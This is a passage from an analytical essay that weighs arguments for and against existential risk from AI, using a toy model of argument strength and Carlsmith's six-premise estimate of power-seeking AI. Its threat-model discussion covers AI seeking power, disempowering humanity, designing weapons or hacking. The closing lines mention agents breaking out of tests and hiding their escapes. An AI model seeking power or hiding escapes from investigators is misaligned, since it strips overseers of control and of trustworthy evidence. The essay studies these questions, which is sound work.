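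Narayanan and Kapoor give a clearer answer in the joint statement. They say the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, so the thesis is falsifiable. But the test depends on deployment, because they don't believe a system can count as strong AGI until it has demonstrated its abilities in the real world. On their definition, a laboratory result would never be enough. Waiting for deployment does little harm when the question is about jobs, but when it is about losing control, the decisive evidence might arrive too late for anyone to use.

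Narayanan replied to Cotra that warning signs will come first. He gave three reasons: progress is continuous by default, people can choose research that keeps it continuous, and without continuity there is no good basis for policy. He compared acting without warning signs to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow, which happens to resemble Alexander's starship analogy. The first two reasons support his expectation, but the third shows only that policy would be easier to make if he were right.

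Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed what they emphasize. In the 2025 guide, they said their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, and put their doubt in a footnote. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, when he and Kapoor announced a new research organization with Rishi Bommasani, they listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement first among the subjects that need evidence. Alexander had called that question the key disagreement a year earlier.

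## Whether both sides are owed the same charity

Someone could accept that the risk argument has had more help than its critics' arguments and see nothing wrong with that. The case for evening things up goes like this:

1. People judge a position by the best argument they have seen for it.
2. The best argument they have seen gets better as more people try to state the case well.
3. So if two positions are equally good and people have made more attempts to state one of them, that one will look better.
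4. People have made more attempts to state the risk argument than to state the skeptics' arguments.
5. So anyone who wants to compare the two should first make up the skeptics' missing attempts.

Only careful readers judge a position by its best argument. Many people judge it by the worst or loudest one they have heard, which can be unfair to either side however much work has gone into better ones. Extra attempts at stating an argument help only if readers can recognize a good version and still find it later. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is easier to attack than the case Carlsmith published four years earlier, but readers can still find his stronger case. Nobody has counted the attempts on each side, though the difference looks large.

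### A toy model

Suppose each attempt to state a case produces an argument with a strength between 0 (worthless) and 1 (as good as possible), with every value equally likely. A single attempt then has an average strength of 0.5. Suppose also that when people make *n* attempts, readers remember only the strongest. The *n* strengths divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the strongest argument sits one gap below 1. Its average strength is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1).

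| Attempts | Average strength of the best one | Gain from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

If two positions are equally good, but one has had nine attempts at arguing for it and the other has had one, the first will look better nine times out of ten, because the best of the ten arguments is equally likely to be any of them. A second attempt on the neglected side also adds about 18 times as much as a tenth attempt on the other side (last column), which is a reason to work on the neglected side apart from fairness.

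These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure an argument on such a scale, and they change with the assumptions. If nine writers copy each other, they have made only one attempt, and the average falls to 0.5. If each writer instead learns from the others, starting from the best version so far and landing at random between it and a perfect argument, the remaining distance halves on average each time, and nine attempts average 0.998. People who restated the risk argument did some of both, so their real advantage could be smaller or larger than in the table.

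How neglected the skeptics look also depends on what counts as an attempt to defend their position. Pinker, Cowen and LeCun have each defended the general claim that AI is unlikely to take control, so skeptics have had plenty of attempts and look much less neglected if every defense of that claim counts. But hardly anyone except Pinker has tried to state his particular argument about intelligence and experiments well. The defenses of the general claim are also mostly first drafts, which often have gaps that a second draft would fill.

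Finally, one position may really be weaker. Suppose that no argument for it can be stronger than 0.6, so that the best of *n* attempts averages 0.6 × *n*/(*n* + 1). Unequal effort can then make the weaker position look better, because its best argument averages 0.54 after nine attempts, while the stronger position's averages 0.5 after one. If the weaker position is the neglected one, unequal effort exaggerates a real difference. With nine attempts for the stronger position and one for the weaker, their best arguments average 0.9 and 0.3, but with nine attempts each they average 0.9 and 0.54. The skeptics could be in this second situation, in which case more work would improve their arguments but they would still be wrong.

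Only more attempts can show how good the neglected position is. Multiplying the best strength by (*n* + 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, works fairly well as a correction when there are nine attempts. With one, it doubles that attempt's strength, so an argument of 0.1 becomes 0.2 and an argument of 0.9 becomes an impossible 1.8.

### Arguments nobody has made

The philosopher Joshi describes the same problem without the arithmetic in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*. Three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: heavy rain, a faulty spillway or a badly maintained outlet pipe. Nobody wants to be the one who casts doubt on the project, so each engineer counts two reasons against one and concludes that the dam is safe, although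 together they know three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold. Joshi argues that an engineer who is aware of the pressure should become less confident that the dam is safe even before hearing what the others know.

This doesn't transfer directly to AI, because LeCun and Pinker haven't kept quiet. But Joshi adds that social pressure also discourages people from looking for counterarguments, and a lack of reward could do the same. A safety researcher gains little by spending a year on the best case against the risk. But an employee of an AI company may have reasons not to mention a danger. Joshi allows for opposing pressures, but thinks that not knowing which is stronger is a reason to be less confident.

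The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks us to consider people who could have become philosophers but chose other careers or died young. Some of them would probably have found good objections to what we now believe. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports a talk in which Ballantyne considered several replies, including that these missing people would have helped every side, so their effects would cancel out. They don't cancel out in the toy model, because a position with one attempt still has 0.5 to gain on average, while a position with nine has only 0.1.

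Pigliucci admired the ingenuity of Ballantyne's argument but asked "so what?", since nobody can consult philosophers who don't exist. That is a fair reply to Ballantyne, but it is weaker here because living people could do much of the missing work on AI skepticism, and some of the skeptics could check it.

### Do failed predictions cost a side its charity?

Pinker expected several weaknesses of AI to last, but they disappeared within a few years. It may not be worth spending time strengthening the arguments of people who keep getting it wrong.

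Skeptics say much the same about people who warn of danger. In the Munk Debate, LeCun listed old fears that now look silly. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and some people believed that passengers wouldn't be able to breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, by someone who leans toward the worried side, makes the argument explicit: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, so people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

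The post objects that LeCun's list includes only technologies that turned out to be safe, and leaves out airships and the pesticides and food additives that harmed people. Anyone could use a list of those to "prove" that AI is unsafe. This is a good objection to the list, but it doesn't refute the premise that most warnings about new technologies were exaggerated. That may well be true, and counting all the warnings, including those that came true, would test it. The post calls the premise improbable without offering a count.

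A commenter suggested a better argument. Fire escaped from engines many times, and engineers responded with firewalls and fire suppression systems until it rarely happened. On this view, technologies became safe because people had time to correct their mistakes, so the question is whether they will have time with AI. The same premise repaired Cowen's argument, and it doesn't depend on how many past warnings were wrong.

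A bad record is a good reason to give less weight to someone's forecasts, and failed predictions also count against a theory that implied them. But anyone can examine Pinker's argument about slow experiments without trusting his forecasts. If failed predictions were a reason to dismiss everyone on the same side, we would have had to dismiss Carlsmith because other people were wrongly afraid of trains.

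### Higher stakes and stranger claims

Another defense of the unequal effort is that wrongly dismissing the case for AI risk could lead to everyone's death, while wrongly dismissing the skeptics would waste some money and time.

This is a good reason to work hard on both answers to the question. People deciding whether to pay for an expensive precaution need to know if the danger is real, so they need to hear the best objection to the risk argument. The defense works better for cheap precautions, such as smoke alarms, than for a long halt to AI development, which would cost much more. A homeowner should buy a smoke alarm whether the chance of a fire is 1 percent or 20 percent, so arguing about the number is a waste of time.

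Skeptics can also point to high stakes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that AI could prevent many deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, if people allow it. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), this could have been a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating. Both sides would therefore claim extra charity if high stakes alone justified it.

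A related view is that people who make extraordinary claims should bear the burden of proof. On this view, people who worry about AI risk have had to build an elaborate case because they predict something that has never happened, while their critics only have to find a flaw in that case.

Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), published on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, gives a useful test for rules like this, which is whether people apply them consistently. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that identity doesn't exist, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. But he relies on identity when he wants his bank to give him back his money. Alexander objects to this selective doubt, but not to a philosopher who doubts identity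 everywhere.

In another of his examples, an official called the Science Czar rejects one study after another that supports a minimum wage. The czar objects that the first study isn't statistically strong enough, that the next shows only a correlation, and that even a worldwide randomized trial might suffer from publication bias. Each complaint is reasonable, but the czar then accepts a statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio because it counts against a minimum wage.

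Both sides in the AI debate sometimes demand more of their opponents' arguments than of their own. Marcus reasonably asks for a convincing account of how AI could kill everyone, but people who expect companies to catch every dangerous flaw in time should then have to explain just as convincingly how the companies will do it. Likewise, someone who demands proof that AI is safe shouldn't be satisfied with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which came without the reasoning behind it.

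Alexander also suggests testing an argument on a "control group", for example by checking whether a statistical argument for the truth of the Gospels works equally well for Mormonism. Corporations could be a control group for instrumental convergence. They have many different goals and nearly all of them seek money and influence, as the theory predicts, but none has taken control of humanity. A believer therefore has to explain why AI would be different, and the obvious answer is that AI would be more capable. Climate change could be a control group for the skeptics' claim that people notice harms and correct them, since people noticed that harm decades ago and have been slow to correct it.

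The rule about extraordinary claims passes the test only as a rule about who should argue first. It can't settle which claim is extraordinary, since humans have also never kept control of anything much more intelligent than themselves. Once people worried about AI risk have made their case, a critic who says that humans will stay in charge is also making a forecast and has to defend it.

### When repair goes too far

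Adding premises can make almost any conclusion look respectable. The philosopher Ralph Johnson had this worry about a textbook rule that told students to give every argument its best possible interpretation. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* quotes his protest, "This is not charity; it is welfare!", which was aimed at critics who rebuild an argument from a bare outline.

In a good example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Sally says the Westboro Baptist Church's views are ridiculous. The church pickets soldiers' funerals with signs about God's hatred of gay people. Priscilla replies that the church is really suggesting that a nation's fate depends on the moral fiber of its people. Her idea may be worth discussing, but it isn't on the signs, and it supports a different conclusion from the church's.

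This suggests that someone repairing an argument may change its premises but must keep its conclusion, or the result is a new position. The new premise must also be easier to believe than the conclusion. The premise about slow experiments that repaired Pinker's argument at least gives critics something definite to attack, but a repair that simply assumed AI will never be dangerous would leave nothing to discuss.

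When people have restated an argument many times, the version that seems best may owe some of its appeal to luck or good writing. Suppose that nine versions are equally strong, but a reader happens to overrate some and underrate others. The reader will prefer the one they overrate most. This is currently more of a problem for the risk argument, but it would affect the skeptics' arguments too if they got the same attention.

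In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, the philosopher Trudy Govier recommends a modest principle of charity and close attention to what people said and in what context. She is content for this to leave some bad arguments looking bad. Her rule works well for establishing what Pinker or Cowen argued, but it is too strict for finding out whether AI is dangerous, because an argument that fails as stated may need only one premise added or changed to become a good one.

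### False balance

Journalists create false balance when they give a fringe view as much coverage as a well-established one. Reading AI risk skeptics' arguments as charitably as arguments for AI risk might seem to make the same mistake.

Levy, in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, discusses Joshi's claim that unless the public sees experts answer even poor objections, both the public and the experts lose some of their justification for believing what the experts say. If experts took this literally, they would have little time for anything else. But they can save work by repairing a poor objection before answering it, because a good answer to the best version of an objection often answers the worse versions too.

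The comparison with fringe views also doesn't fit the AI debate well. Specialists still disagree about whether human extinction from AI is plausible, so there is no settled view for skeptics to be on the fringe of. And equal charity concerns how well people state an argument before judging it, so someone can state both cases as strongly as possible and still conclude that one is hopeless.

A more serious difficulty is that a generous reading of one side can be unfair to the other. In an example from Lewiński, a student says the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. If "some" can mean one person, the claim is easy to defend. If it means at least three, as it usually would, a friend who knows that only one person got in has a good objection. An onlooker who picks the first reading helps the student and makes the friend look unreasonable, while picking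 the second does the opposite.

LeCun's remark that the break-in at Hugging Face was "totally preventable" also has no single reading that is most charitable to both sides. The reading that is easiest to defend makes his critics look as if they have missed the point, and the reading that gives them a strong objection is less charitable to him.

Lewiński would make charity depend on the setting. An analyst could favor the person defending a claim in a cooperative discussion and the person attacking it in a critical one, and people who are vague on purpose would get no charity. He also mentions analyzing the dispute under each reading in turn, but worries that this would take too much effort. He may be right about long debates full of ambiguities, but a few ambiguous phrases cause most of the confusion in the AI debate, so analyzing each reading is worth the effort there.

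### Three kinds of equality

"The same charity" can mean equal faithfulness, equal repair or equal scrutiny after repair. The arguments support these to different degrees.

**Equal faithfulness** means restating each side's arguments as accurately as the other's. None of the objections counts against it, because a terrible record or an argument beyond repair doesn't change what a person said. There is also a moral case for it. Stevens (2021) argues in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* that if you invite someone to argue and then make no real effort to understand their reasons, you only pretend to treat them as an equal, which humiliates them. The duty to make that effort doesn't depend on how well they express themselves, though Stevens makes exceptions for trolls and for good speakers who don't bother to be clear.

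Restating both sides equally accurately can take more work for one than for the other. Carlsmith numbered his premises, while LeCun put part of his case in a Facebook post marked as not really serious. Stevens accepts that when each side argues for its own view, neither has to do much to help the other. But she thinks this leads to the truth only if the two sides argue about equally well and understand their own reasons about equally clearly. Otherwise, the better-prepared side has an advantage. She also recommends asking people whether a restatement still expresses their reasons, as the two sides did when they wrote their joint statement on "AI 2027" and AI as normal technology.

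**Equal repair** is harder to defend. The toy model supports working on the neglected side's arguments until new versions stop being better than old ones, whether that takes three attempts or thirty, rather than giving each side the same number of attempts. Nobody owes this work to Pinker or Cowen personally, and they might not want it. Stevens defends charity on moral grounds but rejects the kind that rewrites people's reasons, quoting Govier's warning that with too much charity "we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves". People who want to know how dangerous AI is should repair the arguments for their own benefit and say which premises they added.

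One way to avoid attributing to people arguments they didn't make is to leave out their names. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by a group of philosophers, reconstructs what they consider the three most popular arguments against the risk but doesn't attribute the premises to any particular critic. They say it doesn't matter for their purpose whether any one author accepts a whole argument. This is a sensible way to examine arguments, and it can't create an iron man. But it also leaves no skeptic in a position to say "that isn't what I meant", so it doesn't help make the reconstructions faithful to what skeptics meant.

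**Equal scrutiny after repair** has the best support of the three, because Alexander's test requires it and because repair without it would be the "welfare" Johnson complained about. Once people have made both arguments as good as they can, they should ask of each how likely its premises are, what evidence would count against them, and whether the same reasoning would lead to something absurd in another case. If someone has just repaired a skeptic's argument by adding a premise, the neglect of the old version is no reason to judge the new one leniently.

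### What skeptics owe the risk argument

Skeptics also restate their opponents' views, and not always well. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes the worry as "killer software and robots that will spring to life" and decide to murder everyone, as in the movies. Andreessen answers that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". But neither Carlsmith's premises nor Russell's coffee robot example requires AI to be alive or to want anyone dead.

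Andreessen also attributes worry about AI risk to the motives of the people who have it. Axios reports that his manifesto lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the names of a supposed six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. A skeptic who dislikes Alexander's aside about LeCun's company should dislike this too.

Critics of Andreessen's essay could have been more generous too. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor's newsletter, rightly objects that he psychoanalyzes worried people instead of answering them. It then jokes that his sentence about AI not being alive could win a prize for fitting the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. But if we add the premise that only evolution gives anything a drive to survive or dominate, the sentence becomes the first part of LeCun's argument, which has problems but deserves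 a serious answer.

Andreessen and his critics have the same duty to represent each other's arguments faithfully, but this would take the critics more work. They would have to construct the best form of his argument themselves, while he only had to look up the best form of the risk argument, which Carlsmith had published two years earlier.

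## What equal charity does to an estimate of the risk

Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability, so a reader can see which premise a critic disputes and how much his overall estimate would change if the critic were right. His figures date from April 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

| Premise | What it claims about the years up to 2070, if the premises above it are true | Carlsmith's probability |
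|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power would bring, and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build it | 80% |
| Difficulty | AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Serious failure | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
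| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. He would have added a point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future.

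### Where each argument belongs

In the crudest versions of their arguments, the skeptics all deny that advanced AI is feasible. In these versions, Bender thinks chatbots are useless, Pinker thinks AI will soon stop improving, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is nothing special. In their strongest forms, the arguments are objections to several different premises.

Bender's argument does bear on Carlsmith's feasibility premise. If AI is reliable mainly where it has been checked against something other than text, it may lack some of the skills that bring power. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, expresses a related doubt in an October interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), where he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. But Carlsmith's premise doesn't require superintelligence, so it could be true even if Jordan is right.

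LeCun questions the premise that AI is hard to make safe. He told reporters in Seoul on October 12 that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: “AI Dominating Humanity Is Science Fiction”*. His reason is that designers can constrain an AI's objectives and correct its faults while it is still weak. The philosopher David Thorstad questions the same premise in a different way in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five challenges to mathematical results that are supposed to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek power.

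Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold power from systems that haven't earned it and to monitor the rest. This bears on the premises about serious failure and disempowerment. Pinker's arguments address three premises. His theory of intelligence concerns feasibility, his point that competent builders test their products concerns difficulty, and the repaired argument about slow experiments concerns disempowerment. Grace raised the main doubt about incentives, that buyers may prefer machines that don't pursue goals. None of these critics relies on denying that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

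Carlsmith had already taken some of this into account. He lists Pinker, LeCun and Zador among the critics whose objections he wanted to address. When he put difficulty at 40 percent, he allowed that training AI hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests might reveal many problems. When he put serious failure at 65 percent, he allowed for smaller accidents that warn people in time. An improved skeptical argument should therefore lower his figures only if it adds something to the version he already considered.

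### How much the progress of 2026 matters

AI agents can now often do a day's skilled programming work, and a model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but even he made an exception for mathematics and software. Perhaps no current system meets all of Carlsmith's conditions, but more than four decades remain until 2070, so setting feasibility to 1 is a reasonable simplification. This raises the product to about 8 percent. Companies also sell agents in large numbers, which removes much of the doubt about incentives, and setting that premise to 1 as well raises the product to about 10 percent.

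Carlsmith had noticed the first of these results himself, in an essay he wrote after GPT-4 came out. His overall estimate of 5 percent, with 65 percent for feasibility, implied that if he saw machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92 percent sure that everything would be fine. He expected to be more frightened than that, so he decided that his overall estimate was too low. Expected fear is questionable evidence, since people with a phobia of flying know they will panic on the plane, and their panic doesn't make a crash more likely. Carlsmith answers that his future self will know much more about AI than he does now.

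It can also be reasonable to expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 percent. If you then find no sign at the place where one would have ruled out a waterfall, the risk rises to 10 percent, though you will probably still survive.

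How much a skeptic should change their mind depends on which premise they doubted. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the risk at 0.5 percent. Ann thinks there is a 1 percent chance that such AI is feasible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the remaining premises all hold. Ben has the two probabilities the other way around. Once both accept that such AI is feasible, Ann's estimate rises to 50 percent, because feasibility was her main doubt, while Ben's rises only to 1 percent.

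Many careful skeptics resemble Ben. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the probabilities that superforecasters gave Carlsmith's premises in May 2023. They gave the first three 80, 90 and 58 percent, all higher than his own figures, but the last three only 25, 5 and 40 percent. Their overall estimate was 1 percent. Raising the first premise, feasibility, from 80 to 100 percent would increase that estimate by only a quarter. The progress of 2026 doesn't refute these forecasters, because they had expected AI to become this capable and their disagreement was about what would happen next. Someone who knew only the crude versions of skepticism would think it had refuted them.

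Carlsmith suggests a check that works for both sides. People with consistent beliefs should never see more than a 50 percent chance that their estimate will later double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. A skeptic at 0.1 percent should therefore be at least 90 percent sure of never reaching 1 percent. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom should be at least 99 percent sure that good news will never lower their estimate to 99 percent.

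### One doubt counted three times

If LeCun's argument is good, it should lower the figure for difficulty. Halving that figure reduces the product from 8 percent to about 4 percent. Also halving the figures for serious failure and disempowerment, to account for Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, reduces it to 1 percent. These are only illustrations, because the arguments don't show that a half is the right reduction.

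The last step goes too far, even as an illustration, because LeCun's argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's, and the repaired version of Cowen's all depend largely on the same claim, that people will notice and fix what is wrong with AI before it becomes too powerful. Suppose this claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, that the risk disappears if it is true, and that Carlsmith's figures are right if it is false. The risk is then half of 8 percent, or 4 percent, however many critics rely on the claim. Reaching 1 percent requires halving the risk once for each argument, which counts the same doubt three times.

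The premises are connected in other ways. If AI becomes capable early, people have less time to learn how to make it safe, so evidence that makes the feasibility premise more likely should also make the difficulty premise more likely. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrives after 2070. And if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably been careless, which makes disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his figure for disempowerment for a similar reason.

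Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about the claim the skeptics share. Soares calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expects them to waste any warning about AI too. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to how strongly people reacted to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might ban AI research and threaten to bomb those that continued it. Soares replied that we shouldn't expect an AI that can do that much harm but no more, because that range of ability is too narrow.

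The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both of them, since it exposed careless companies but did so while the agents were still weak. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* gives developers only a 30 percent chance of catching a rogue superintelligence in time. Its author is still more optimistic about this than a year ago, because the dangers now seem more likely to emerge gradually.

### A repair that lowers the estimate and one that doesn't

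Pinker's published claim that intelligence is not a single quantity does little to change Carlsmith's overall risk estimate, because AI has become better at many things at once. The repaired version, in which an AI would need slow physical experiments that people could recognize and stop, changes the estimate more.

Soares, who believes in the risk, says the opposite. He writes that building nanomachines able to kill everyone is "very likely bottlenecked on cognition alone", meaning that a good enough thinker could do it. He argues that living cells already contain machinery that builds proteins, so an AI that understood protein folding could design its own machines and hire people over the internet to make the parts. Carlsmith replied that without nanotechnology and biotechnology, stories of an AI takeover "get harder to tell", especially if the AI can't hack into everything. So Carlsmith,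 who also takes the risk seriously, agrees that a good deal depends on technologies where Pinker's objection is strongest.

Suppose half of Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment comes from routes that require an AI to invent weapons, and the repaired argument makes those routes half as likely. Disempowerment falls to 30 percent, and the product falls from 8 to about 6 percent. Someone who answered only Pinker's original claim would miss this reduction. The reduction is limited because the argument does little to lower the probability of disempowerment by an AI that relies on hacking, or by one that people trust to run their laboratories.

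Bender's repaired argument doesn't lower the estimate in the same way. Even if AI will excel only where it gets quick and accurate feedback, feasibility stays close to 1. Carlsmith's examples of tasks that confer power include engineering and hacking, where a system can often test its work quickly, and AI needs to beat the best humans at only some of the tasks that confer power. A defender of Bender could apply the argument to disempowerment instead, since an AI can't practice running a country. But the argument would then be nearly the same as Pinker's, that some knowledge comes only from slow contact with the world, and a reader who has already lowered the probability of disempowerment because of Pinker's argument has little reason to lower it again.

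### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method itself produced a low estimate. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50 percent. An argument with *n* steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, whatever the argument is about.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him little chance of getting through them all. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Silver had probably judged the later stages from what he believed at the start, instead of imagining a world in which Trump had already won the earlier ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people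 who have learned to distrust overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. By late March, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance, which required roughly 80 percent for winning enough delegates and 90 percent for then getting through the convention, figures that might have looked overconfident without the market.

The superforecasters' answers fit this criticism. Multiplying their median figures for the six premises gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave for all the premises together. Some of the gap may arise because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' own products. But small errors also compound, and putting each of six premises a tenth too low gives a product that is only 53 percent of what it should be.

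Carlsmith defends some splitting of arguments into separate premises. The claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, combines three claims, and anyone who judged it in one go would probably overestimate its probability. He thinks the argument for AI risk has at least two separate parts, that such AI arrives and that people then lose control. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't determine his answer, because he chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones. Soares's estimates show that multiplying doesn't have to produce a low number, since he got 77 percent from the version with three premises and 69 percent from the one with six.

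The estimate also depends on which outcome is divided into steps. Soares imagines someone who thinks that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives humanity only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid catastrophe when he should ask how they could reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of Soares's conditions aren't met, for example if alignment is easy enough for researchers who aren't very competent to solve.

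A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* felt that 95 percent confidence in avoiding disaster was too high. But it is high only if one should expect disaster by default, and the two sides disagree about whether one should.

Dividing a claim into parts can also make an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about estimates built from many alternative routes to the same outcome. If someone lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each 5 percent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40 percent, and each added item raises it further. A believer who criticizes Carlsmith's six steps should be just as suspicious of a list like this.

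Michael Shermer's argument that doomsday requires a long series of events needs the same care. It is strongest when the events have separate causes, as a lightning strike and a shark attack do. The later steps of the risk argument share causes such as haste and carelessness, so Shermer can't treat each step as an independent chance to avoid disaster.

### Cowen's objection to the numbers

Cowen distrusts long chains of argument about the future, so he would probably reject this exercise. The strongest version of his objection is that any list of premises written in advance leaves out most of what will matter, so we learn almost nothing by multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith partly agrees, saying that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

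Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, has similar doubts about estimates as high as 80 percent, though he considers the risk important. He argues that a chain of reasoning becomes more uncertain when its concepts are imperfect, and that some arguments are more likely than others to be found and passed on. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of the second problem, because the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. This could have raised all of his figures by an unknown amount.

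One response is to replace single numbers with probability distributions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reviews Carlsmith's estimate and recommends a distribution for each uncertain quantity. Distributions show how unsure someone is about each premise, but a person still has to choose them. Carlsmith experimented with distributions and found that they narrowed his results but missed some connections between premises.

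Cowen's objection, like Pinker's complaint that nobody can calculate the odds, makes the estimate less certain but not lower. If the numbers are worthless, that applies to the superforecasters' 0.2 percent as much as to Soares's 77 percent.

Even someone who ignores the numbers can use the premises to see which evidence matters. If AI proved another famous theorem, that should now change few people's minds about the risk, since hardly any of the strong skeptical arguments rely on AI being unable to do such things. Several years in which agents became much more capable and stopped breaking out of their tests would support LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the repaired version of Cowen's argument, provided investigators could be confident that the agents weren't just getting better at hiding their escapes.
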